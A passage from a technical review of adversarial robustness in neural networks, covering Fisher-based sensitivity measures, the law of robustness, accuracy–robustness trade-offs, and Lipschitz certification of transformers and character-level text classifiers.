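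The Carlini–Wagner results are also a poor measure of robustness. That attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so its success rate after only 20 steps partly depends on how fast it changes the input. Zhang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

The average reciprocal is also unstable, because the reciprocal grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, so a few very confident images can dominate the average. VGG16 has by far the highest value in the table, but in another CIFAR-10 comparison in the same paper it has the lowest of the four, 1.04.

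In this experiment, weighting by confidence added little to the plain gradient. For three of the four networks, the Fisher norm is nine to ten times the square of the gradient norm. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that adversarial training of ResNet18 reduced the success of the Carlini–Wagner attack by 68% and the Fisher norm by 66%, but the gradient norm by only 42%. The same relation explains this difference, because when the gradient norm falls by 42%, its square falls by 66%. The Fisher norm's close match with the attack may therefore be a coincidence. The paper also reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 across individual images, but these compare the Fisher measure with the gradient norm, not with attack success.

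Comparisons between datasets went worse. The table shows the results for ResNet18.

| Dataset | Gradient norm | Fisher norm | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 0.57 | 5.95 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.17 | 1.11 | 95.2 |

The network with the smallest gradients was the easiest to attack, and the one with the largest was the hardest. This is probably because the gradient norm does not account for the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, that gap is often small, so even a small gradient is enough to change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons across datasets reflect the data as well as the model.

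The paper also uses product bounds to rank the architectures theoretically. From least to most robust, the order is DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. The paper calls this ranking largely consistent with the experiments, but in those experiments VGG16 was the most robust of the four under both attacks.

The measure is also slow to compute, taking about three times as long as the PGD attack on ResNet18. A version for models with hidden weights estimates slopes along random directions instead. Random directions rarely come close to the steepest one, so on the medical images this version returned 0.0056, while the full calculation gave 5.95.

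According to an appendix, the Fisher norm sets an upper limit on the average radius that randomized smoothing can certify. The ramp network is a counterexample. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the Fisher norm and the supposed limit are zero too, but smoothing certifies a radius of 1.5.

### A Fisher distance between prompts

The same matrix can measure how differently a language model responds to two prompts. The model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns a probability for every possible next token. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) measures a change δ in the embeddings by √(δᵀF(x)δ), where the matrix F(x) is computed from the next-token probabilities. Mathematicians call this a pullback metric because it uses distances between outputs to define distances between inputs.

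The metric was tested on 200 invented messages to a bank's chatbot, each with 50 versions that differed in a single token. For every pair of versions of the same message, the test compared the distance predicted by the metric with the actual divergence between the model's next-token probabilities. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, the average rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary distance between the embeddings.

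The version that reached 0.84 averages the measure along the straight line between the two prompts. This partly fixes a weakness of every measure computed at a single point. In the ramp network, the gradient at x = 2 predicts no change between there and x = 0, but an average along the line includes the slope between 1 and 0.

The high correlation is unsurprising, because the Fisher matrix approximates the same divergence that Cavanagh and colleagues used as the correct answer. The experiment also shows that the approximation still works when a whole token changes, which is not a tiny perturbation. But the experiment does not measure resistance to attack, because a large shift in the next-token probabilities can be harmless and an attacker may need only a small one. Anyone with both prompts can also calculate the divergence directly by running the model on them, so the metric is more useful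 for studying which kinds of edit a model is sensitive to. In this dataset, changes to function words such as "the" or "of" disrupted the output most.

### Distance to the decision boundary

All these measures are meant to predict the distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. That distance depends only on the network's decisions, so rescaling the scores does not change it. Researchers can rarely compute it exactly for a large network, so they use certificates to bound it from below and attacks to bound it from above. The margin divided by the gradient norm is only a rough substitute, since it is infinite for the ramp network at x = 2.

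The answer also depends on which directions a measure considers. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and many researchers assume that they lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Suppose an input has two coordinates, the score is x₁ + 10x₂ with the decision boundary at zero, and all real data have x₂ = 0. From (1, 0), the boundary is 1 away along the manifold but only about 0.10 away along the gradient, which points off the manifold. A measure restricted to the manifold therefore makes this classifier look ten times as robust. It suits natural variation, such as a change of lighting, but an attacker who can edit pixels freely will take the shorter route.

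### Huang's geometric theory

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) argues that margins, certificates and attack success rates each capture "only one projection of a richer underlying structure". The theory first assigns every point on the data manifold an escape energy, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that takes the point to the decision boundary, given a way of measuring size and a set of permitted paths. The paths may leave the manifold, so the theory covers both kinds of distance in the example above.

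The share of the data that is vulnerable at budget δ is the share with an escape energy of at most δ. For the ramp network, the escape energy at x is |x − 0.5|. If the data are spread evenly from 0 to 2, a budget of 0.1 makes 10% of them vulnerable and a budget of 0.5 makes 50% vulnerable. Above 0.5, the share grows half as fast with the budget, because all the data on the negative side are already vulnerable.

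Measuring robust accuracy at a single radius gives only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against radius. Suppose two networks classify every image correctly. In the first, half the images are 0.1 from the decision boundary and half are 2 away. In the second, half are 0.9 away and half are 1.1 away. At radius 1 both have a robust accuracy of 50%, but at radius 0.5 the first still has 50% and the second has 100%.

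Huang distinguishes whether a short route to the boundary exists from whether an attack can find it. At x = 2 in the ramp network, the boundary is 1.5 away, but an attack that follows the gradient never moves. In the theory, an attack's rate of progress depends on how steeply the escape energy falls and on the angle between the attack's step and the direction of steepest fall. A step at 60 degrees to that direction, for example, makes half as much progress as a step of the same length along it. Under further assumptions, Huang proves that if an attack succeeds and its progress never becomes too slow, it needs a perturbation no larger than a fixed multiple of the escape energy.

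The work is entirely theoretical. Its theorems assume that the escape energy varies regularly and that attacks always move in directions that appear to lead towards the boundary, along with several other conditions that nobody has checked on a trained network. The distinction between vulnerability and a particular attack's success is sound but familiar. It is why researchers run several attacks and plot robust accuracy against radius.

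Researchers could test the theory on many networks with the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy at one radius. For each network, they could estimate how the amount of vulnerable data changes across small perturbation budgets, then use the theory to predict robust accuracy under AutoAttack at larger budgets. They could also measure the angle between an attack's steps and the direction of the closest known adversarial example, and check whether attacks with larger angles produce unnecessarily large perturbations. If neither quantity predicted anything that ordinary robust accuracy did not, the theory would help describe robustness but not measure it.

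### Choosing a measure

None of these smoothness measures can replace a strong attack for deciding which of two networks is harder to fool. For proving robustness, the right measure is the margin divided by a sound upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because that quotient gives the certified radius directly.

Gradient norms and local Lipschitz constants are reasonable measures for monitoring networks with the same architecture and data, as long as margins are tracked too, but they are poor guides across datasets. Qin and colleagues showed experimentally that the error of a linear prediction, which local linearity regularisation penalises, is a useful warning sign during adversarial training. There is good evidence that the Fisher measure can estimate how much a small edit will change a model's output probabilities, but very little that it can rank networks by robustness.

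## Does a smooth network have to be less accurate?

Smooth networks usually classify clean images less accurately than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly, about 20 percentage points less than an adversarially trained Swin transformer. If images of different classes are far enough apart, there is a classifier that is both smooth and perfectly accurate, so smoothness alone does not force this loss. The difficulty is finding that classifier with limited parameters and training images.

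### Separated classes allow both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data they construct a classifier that gives class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest input of class i) / r

and predicts the class with the lowest score. The distance is to every input that could belong to the class, not only to those in a training set.

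If x belongs to class y, its score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖, and so each score by at most ‖δ‖/r. A perturbation shorter than r therefore changes each score by less than 1, and y still has the lowest. Yang and colleagues state the result for local Lipschitz constants, but the same inequality holds for any two inputs, so each score is 1/r-Lipschitz everywhere. For example, if the negative class covers all numbers up to 0 and the positive class all numbers from 1 up, r is 0.5. The construction puts the boundary at 0.5, as the ramp network does.

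"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measured l-infinity distances in four datasets to see whether real images from different classes are separated. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Separation needed (twice the usual attack radius) |
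|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

In all four datasets, the classes are far enough apart for the l-infinity radii tested. The figures exclude a few bad examples, such as copies of one SVHN picture with different labels. The l2 distance between two images is never smaller than the l-infinity distance and is usually many times larger, so the classes are probably also far enough apart for the common l2 radius of 0.141.

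Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that a trade-off may be inevitable, using an artificial dataset with many weak features. Each feature is r or −r, depending on the label, plus Gaussian noise. Together the features predict the label very well, but an attacker who can shift each one by 2r can reverse all their means. Yang and colleagues replied that these data are not r-separated, because Gaussian noise can place examples of either class anywhere, and that the argument needs perturbations of at least 2r.

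Their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and rarer images of different classes may be closer together or even identical. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that such overlap caps certified accuracy, since no classifier can be right about both classes where they overlap. But on every dataset tested, including CIFAR-10, the estimated cap was higher than the best certified training had reached, so overlap cannot explain the whole gap.

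### Why training misses this classifier

Nobody knows every possible image of a class. Measuring distances to the training images instead turns the construction into the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that this classifier can reach 99% robust accuracy with a huge enough training set. If some classifier is robust at l-infinity radius δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough for radius δ/2, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072, and the separation between its classes gives δ = 0.106, so the formula gives 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. A better method may need far fewer.

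Neural networks do better than this bound suggests, but they generalise poorly when they have to be robust. Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten gradient steps at radius 0.031. Under attack, it correctly classified 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. Without the attack, it correctly classified 99.8% of training images and 83.5% of test images, compared with 93.8% of test images for an ordinary network. The function it had learned was smooth and accurate around the training images, but this did not carry over to new ones.

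They suggest dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, as a partial remedy. It worked on SVHN, where the best accuracy under attack rose from 58.1% to 63.2%. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed mostly because training accuracy fell by 12 points. With standard adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered accuracy under attack and made the network less smooth.

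### A Lipschitz limit allows any decision boundary

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a Lipschitz limit does not prevent a classifier from representing complicated decisions, although some researchers have argued that it does. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions. More generally, the signed distance to any boundary between two classes is a 1-Lipschitz score, however jagged the boundary is. A regression model can't be replaced in this way, because the values of its output matter and not only the sign.

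One 1-Lipschitz network learned to follow an almost fractal boundary shaped like a snowflake. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which a network can only memorise.

### Scale moves a network between accuracy and certificates

If the limit does not exclude accurate classifiers, the loss must be steering training away from them. Béthune and colleagues trace this to a constant τ that multiplies the scores before the loss. (They call τ a temperature, though most authors divide by the temperature.) With two classes, label y equal to 1 or −1 and score f, the loss is

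log(1 + exp(−yτf)).

An ordinary network can make this loss arbitrarily small by enlarging its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so τ determines which examples training focuses on. If the network gets one image wrong by a score of 0.2 and another right by the same amount, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is e^(0.2τ) times as large for the misclassified image. At τ = 1 this ratio is only 1.2, so training works almost as much on enlarging margins as on correcting errors. At τ = 50 the ratio is about 22,000, and training concentrates on the errors.

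As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average of yf, which is the average certified radius if errors count as negative. This can greatly reduce accuracy. For example, suppose 100 positive and 100 negative examples lie along a line in the order +, +, −, +, −, …, +, −, −. The score that maximises the average falls steadily from left to right, so the classifier has a single threshold and gets at least 98 of the 200 examples wrong. A 1-Lipschitz score that changes sign wherever the label changes would classify them all correctly. With a suitable loss setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

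Changing τ is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz limit L, so researchers can adjust L instead. *LiST* did this with a ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10. The last two rows are ordinary ResNet-18s with no limit on L, which have no useful certificates.

| Limit L during training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at radius 0.141 (%) | Under AutoAttack at radius 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
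| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| None, ordinary training | 93.0 | none | 0.3 |
| None, adversarial training | 87.0 | none | 61.9 |

L = 4 does better than L = 1 in every column, so there is no trade-off at the bottom of the range. Above 4, accuracy rises but certified accuracy falls sharply. Part of this drop comes from loose certificates. At L = 128, almost no images are certified at radius 0.141, yet a strong attack fails on a third of the images at more than three times that radius.

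L has to be set during training, because rescaling a finished network's scores leaves every certified radius unchanged. Engineers still rescale scores to calibrate a network, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *LiST* uses this calibration to choose L. After each pass through the training data, the program finds the constant T that would best calibrate the scores and replaces L by L/T. If L is 40 and T is 1.25, the network is overconfident, and L drops to 32. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

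The resulting network had well-calibrated confidence and 86.6% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy was only 34.5%, a little over half the figure for L = 4. (Another table, for what seems to be the same setting, gives 25.8%.) Calibration is a sensible way to choose L if the confidence scores matter, but good calibration doesn't imply robustness. With 10,000 training images instead of 50,000, L settled at 15.7 and certified accuracy was higher, at 37.6%. Users who want larger certificates can subtract an offset from the true class's score in the loss. With an offset of 3, certified accuracy rose to 63.1% and calibration stayed good, but clean accuracy fell to 76.9%.

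### The law of robustness

A smooth, accurate classifier may exist and still be too complicated for a network of a given size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the size. Take n training examples whose inputs have d dimensions and a typical length of about 1, with labels between −1 and 1. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance σ², so that even the best predictor has a mean squared error of σ². If a model with p parameters gets its training error down to σ² − ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

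(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. A model that fits the noise and keeps its Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore needs about nd parameters. Without smoothness about n are enough, just as n equations usually need only n unknowns.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, each with d = 3,072 dimensions. Ignoring ε/σ and the constants, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters and 5.5 for one with 5 million. The bound falls to 1 only at about 154 million parameters.

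The proof works by counting functions. Suppose each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and pick one L-Lipschitz function before seeing the data. In high dimensions, such a function is nearly constant over most inputs, so it cannot often be close to 1 and also often be close to −1. For at least one of these values, the probability that the function is close to it is at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the examples have that value as their label, so the chance that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², and solving this condition for L gives the law.

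A simple construction nearly matches the bound. If the training inputs are at least 1 apart, we can place a bump of radius 1/2 around each, with the label as its height. The sum of the bumps fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and takes n(d + 1) numbers to store. But it is useless as a predictor, because in high dimensions almost every new input lies outside all the bumps, where the function returns 0. The law sets a minimum size for fitting the training data smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data.

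### What the law assumes

The proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that every Lipschitz function of the inputs concentrates tightly around its mean. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both have this property. The factor d in the law comes from this assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it, and the bound becomes about √(n/p), which no longer requires a smooth model to have more than about n parameters. The paper also gives a second bound, n^(1/d), which does not depend on the model, but for CIFAR-10 it is only 1.004, ignoring constant factors.

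Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that a weaker form of concentration preserves the original rate if the model is not too large. The limit is about 16 parameters per training example, which excludes models with on the order of nd parameters. For larger models, the guarantee weakens to about n√d/p, as Bubeck and Sellke had noted. On CIFAR-10, the minimum number of parameters for L = 1 would then be 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter also constructs data for which this weakening actually occurs, but only for models whose complexity is more than 200 million times n.

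The law also requires a limit on the size of the parameters, because one enormous weight can store as much information as many ordinary ones. Bubeck and Sellke give examples of three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that, up to one logarithmic factor, the law holds for two-layer networks even when their weights are unlimited, provided the activation is ReLU or another continuous piecewise-linear function.

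The assumption of noisy labels is the hardest to apply to image benchmarks, which have few wrong labels. Without noise, the true labels might follow a simple smooth function that a small model can represent. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hardest part of the task as noise, and they compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which adversarial training began to work at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters if MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. They call this comparison "highly speculative", and it is a weak test because the range for the dimension is so wide. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least five times as many as the largest LipNeXt has.

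The law still applies when a large network is compressed into a small one, but not when training stops before the network fits the noise. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows another reason why stopping early can be wise. Suppose the noise level is 0.10, the clean training error 0.02, the Lipschitz constant 1 and the attack radius 0.1. The training error under attack is then at most (√0.02 + 0.1)², or 0.058, while the test error under attack is at least 0.10, so fitting the noise guarantees a gap between the two.

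The original law concerns squared error, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends it to classifiers. They also need about nd parameters to have both low training error and predictions that are confident relative to the Lipschitz constant. Size alone is not enough. Peter cites work in which a simple model that trains only its last layer stays fragile at every size, while another kind of model becomes robust at about nd parameters.

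### An extra obstacle for l-infinity perturbations

Bubeck and Sellke prove their law for the l2 norm and expect a version to hold for l-infinity, where a network's architecture can cause a separate problem. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) studies inputs of zeros and ones whose labels depend only on the number of ones. Any two different inputs differ by 1 in some coordinate, so a Lipschitz classifier can certify an l-infinity radius of 1/2. In a standard Lipschitz network, each layer has a limited Lipschitz constant in the l-infinity norm, and the activation acts on each number separately. For every non-constant labelling rule of this kind, there is a dataset of d-dimensional inputs on which these networks can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d).

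One example is the task of detecting whether a black image of d pixels contains a single white pixel. The largest pixel value minus 1/2 is a 1-Lipschitz score that certifies a radius of 1/2. A single linear layer has to use a weighted sum instead, and its absolute weights can add up to at most 1. Because any pixel could be the white one, each gets a weight of only 1/d, and one white pixel raises the score by 1/d. The certified radius is then 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for an MNIST image. By the theorem, adding more standard layers does not help for some datasets of this kind.

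A smooth and accurate classifier exists, so the difficulty in obtaining one comes from the network's layers and activations. MaxMin, the sorting activation from 1-Lipschitz networks, computes the larger of two numbers exactly, so ten layers of pairwise comparisons can find the largest of 784 pixel values.

### Robust classifiers need more data

Prach and Lampert give an example in which accuracy is easy to learn and robustness is practically impossible. Each input has d − 1 large coordinates, all 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, through an arbitrary rule. A classifier that uses the tiny coordinate is always right, but a tiny perturbation can erase that coordinate. A robust classifier has to use the rule instead, and learning the rule requires seeing almost every combination of the large coordinates. With 50,000 training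 examples and d = 23, there are 4.2 million combinations, so any learner has to guess on about 99% of them. Its robust accuracy therefore averages less than 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Something similar seems to happen in CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks can use faint patterns that a robust network has to ignore. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what was left, compared with 43% on the top 16 directions alone, which hold 72% of the variance. When they combined those 16 with the low-variance directions and left out the middle, ordinary training reached 86% and robust training 35%.

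More training data reliably improves the certified accuracy of smooth networks. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, adjusting the number of passes to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 0.141. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. Over a wider range, the curve of certified accuracy against training set size is S-shaped. It starts almost flat on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class, and flattens again on MNIST as accuracy nears 100%.

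Whether a learner can find a robust classifier also depends on where the examples lie. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes that a straight line can separate with a margin of exactly r. Many lines classify everything correctly, but only one is robust at radius r, and a learner can locate it only from examples near the edges of the classes.

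### What explains the remaining gap?

A shortage of parameters explains little of the gap on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks that certified almost the whole training set, in one case at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. They also built an architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss. Larger networks will help once there is more data to fit. They already help on ImageNet, where LipNeXt was still improving with width.

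Better methods have mattered at least as much as extra data. Between 2021 and 2026, new methods raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.141 by about 12 points using the same 50,000 training images. Generated images and a larger network together gave LipNeXt another 8 or 9 points. With those images, LipNeXt almost matches the clean accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18 in the table above, though the ResNet had no extra images.

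The same table shows how much accuracy a network can lose because of the way smoothness is enforced. The adversarially trained network and the one with L = 32 have almost the same clean accuracy, but under the same attack the first is 61.9% accurate and the second 41.9%. The restricted layers and the training loss are probably responsible for this 20-point gap. Class overlap and a shortage of data can't explain it, since both networks learned the same task from the same images.

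But adversarial training without a certificate still falls well short of perfect robustness, and more data will not easily close that gap. Brau and colleagues report that the best CIFAR-10 result from this kind of training, 74% accuracy under attack, took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The trend fitted to those experiments levels off at about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many.

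## Can transformers, text models and segmentation models be certified this way?

Most Lipschitz-certified networks so far classify whole images, and none of these, including LipNeXt, uses attention, the central operation of transformers. Researchers have extended Lipschitz certificates to small convolutional text classifiers and to networks that label every pixel of an image, but with weaker results. Transformers are harder to certify, and in October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

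### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. In the standard version, the weights come from dot products between tokens, so the layer multiplies the input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this standard version has no finite Lipschitz constant under any lp norm.

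Their proof is easiest to follow when each of the N tokens is a single number. The output for token i is then the average of all the xⱼ, with weights proportional to exp(a·xᵢxⱼ), where a is a learned constant. If xᵢ is 0, every weight is 1/N, and the output changes with xᵢ at a rate of

a × (variance of x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

For a = 1 and the sequence (0, s, −s), this slope is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 at s = 1, 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100. At s = 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8, because the weight on the second token rises from 33% to 66%. The slope has no upper limit because s can be arbitrarily large.

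### Does it help to keep the inputs small?

Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, and real transformers bound them by normalising each token. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens of length at most R, the l2 constant of one attention head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging and A combines the matrices that determine the weights. With 100 tokens and both norms equal to 1, the bound is 39 for R = 1. For R = 15.5, roughly the average token length in one of the layers they tested, it is about 8,300.

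The growth with √n is unavoidable in the worst case, because some sequences reach it. Another theorem in the same paper shows that for almost every sequence, the slope approaches a limit of at most ‖V‖√n as the tokens are scaled up, so it stops depending on R. This is not enough for a certificate, which must also cover the exceptions, including sequences like (0, s, −s).

Castin and colleagues also measured the slopes of individual layers in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, on passages of 2 to 100 tokens. The slope grew roughly as the fourth root of the length, so a passage 50 times as long had a slope about 2.7 times as large. But in the pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than the square root of the length, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors. These slopes were sampled, so they cannot support a certificate.

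Layer normalisation can also increase the Lipschitz constant. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, so it greatly amplifies changes to tokens whose entries are nearly equal. Programs usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but if that constant is 10⁻⁵, the layer can still amplify a change by a factor of about 316.

### Distances or cosines instead of dot products

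Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, so that distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example with s = 10, the slope falls from 67 to 1. The layer is Lipschitz only if it uses the same matrix for both tokens being compared, whereas standard attention uses two. The bound on its Lipschitz constant still grows with the sequence length N, roughly as log N under the l-infinity norm and √N·log N under l2.

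They tested the change on predicting the next character of English text. Distance-based attention performed almost as well as the standard kind, and sharing the matrix made it slightly worse. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound reduced performance more, but extra layers made up for most of the drop. With a fixed learning rate, the best test losses were 1.017 for standard attention, 1.008 for the distance-based version and 1.029 for the version divided by its bound. The Lipschitz versions trained stably at 18 layers, while standard attention failed beyond 10. The experiments examined stability and invertibility and did not compute certified radii.

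LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Xianbiao Qi and colleagues published in 2023, uses cosine similarity, which is always between −1 and 1. Computing it requires dividing each vector by its length, which is unstable when the length is near zero, so the Lipschitz bound depends on a small constant added to the division. With that constant at 10⁻⁶ and the other settings that Newhouse and colleagues used, the bound for one attention layer is at least 390 million times the norm of one of its weight matrices. They also point out that the official LipsFormer code sets the constant to zero, which may leave no finite bound.

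### Transformers with limits on their weights

Newhouse and colleagues, whose two small image classifiers were described earlier, also trained transformers with a limit on every weight matrix throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and divided the dot products by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. This makes attention 1-Lipschitz with respect to the vectors entering it if they all have a root-mean-square (RMS) length of at most 1. For longer vectors, the bound grows with the product of two of their lengths. A standard transformer's residual connections add each block's output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant even if the block is 1-Lipschitz, so they replaced the sum with a weighted average.

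With the Muon optimiser, each update has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − λη at each step, therefore keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix below 1/λ. A method called spectral soft cap acts mainly on large singular values. It replaces each singular value σ with τ = σ − ασ³, and then replaces τ with τ + ατ³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 0.5 barely changes, while 2 falls to 1.37.

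The smallest transformers had 2 million parameters and predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the correct character 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, but that baseline used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned. Results were much worse at 145 million parameters, on text from the internet.

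| Model with 145 million parameters | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy (%) | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |
| LipsFormer, reimplemented | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 61 |

The model that matched the ordinary transformer also needed four times as much training text. Its bound is enormous because it is a product of worst cases. With weight norms of 16, a fully connected block can amplify a change 227 times, and after the weighted average the block still multiplies the bound by about 10. Attention makes this worse because its bound depends on the product of two vector lengths, and the limits on those lengths grow from layer to layer. The small activations suggest that the true constant is far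 lower, but nobody has proved a useful value.

None of these bounds is small enough to give a useful certificate against changes to the text, and Newhouse and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Two unrelated embeddings of RMS length 1 are about 1.41 apart, so the Shakespeare model's bound of 2 allows swapping one character to move the scores by an RMS length of up to 2.8. Over the dataset's 65 characters, that could erase a lead of 32, which corresponds to a first choice about 80 trillion times as likely as the runner-up. For the larger model, with a bound of 10 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a prediction would need a lead of around 4,500 to be certified. The limits were more useful for training, which stayed stable without layer normalisation, while the same model without limits diverged.

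### What counts as a small change to text?

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but the smallest possible edit to a text replaces, inserts or deletes a whole character. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of these edits needed to turn one text into another. A single edit can reverse the meaning, as when "not guilty" becomes "now guilty". A classifier certified to give both phrases the same label would be wrong about one of them. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes are well separated in common datasets.

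Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, adapted Lipschitz certificates to this setting. Their method, LipsLev, has to compare sequences of different lengths inside the network, where characters are represented as vectors. It therefore uses a version of edit distance in which replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. LipsLev computes the product bound under this distance. Dividing the margin by this bound and rounding down gives the number of edits that should leave the prediction unchanged. For example, a margin of 2.7 and a bound of 1 give two edits.

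The theorem behind LipsLev holds for replacements but is false for insertions and deletions, which shift the rest of the text relative to the convolution kernel. Suppose the characters a and b have embeddings 1 and −1, and a kernel of length 10 alternates between 1 and −1. Deleting the 15th character of a 30-character text that alternates between a and b then changes the sum of the ReLU outputs by 30, but the theorem allows a change of at most 20 per edit. For a single convolutional layer with kernels of length 10, multiplying the theorem's constant by six always gives a valid bound.

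The table shows the published results for networks with one convolutional layer. The networks classify news articles by topic (AG-News), film reviews by sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and articles as real or fake (Fake-News). For each dataset, the table gives the version with the best certified accuracy at two edits.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust to every single edit, by exhaustive search (%) | LipsLev, 1 edit (%) | Under attack, 2 edits (%) | LipsLev, 2 edits (%) |
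|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 69.6 | 61.0 | 28.7 | 52.2 | 6.8 |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

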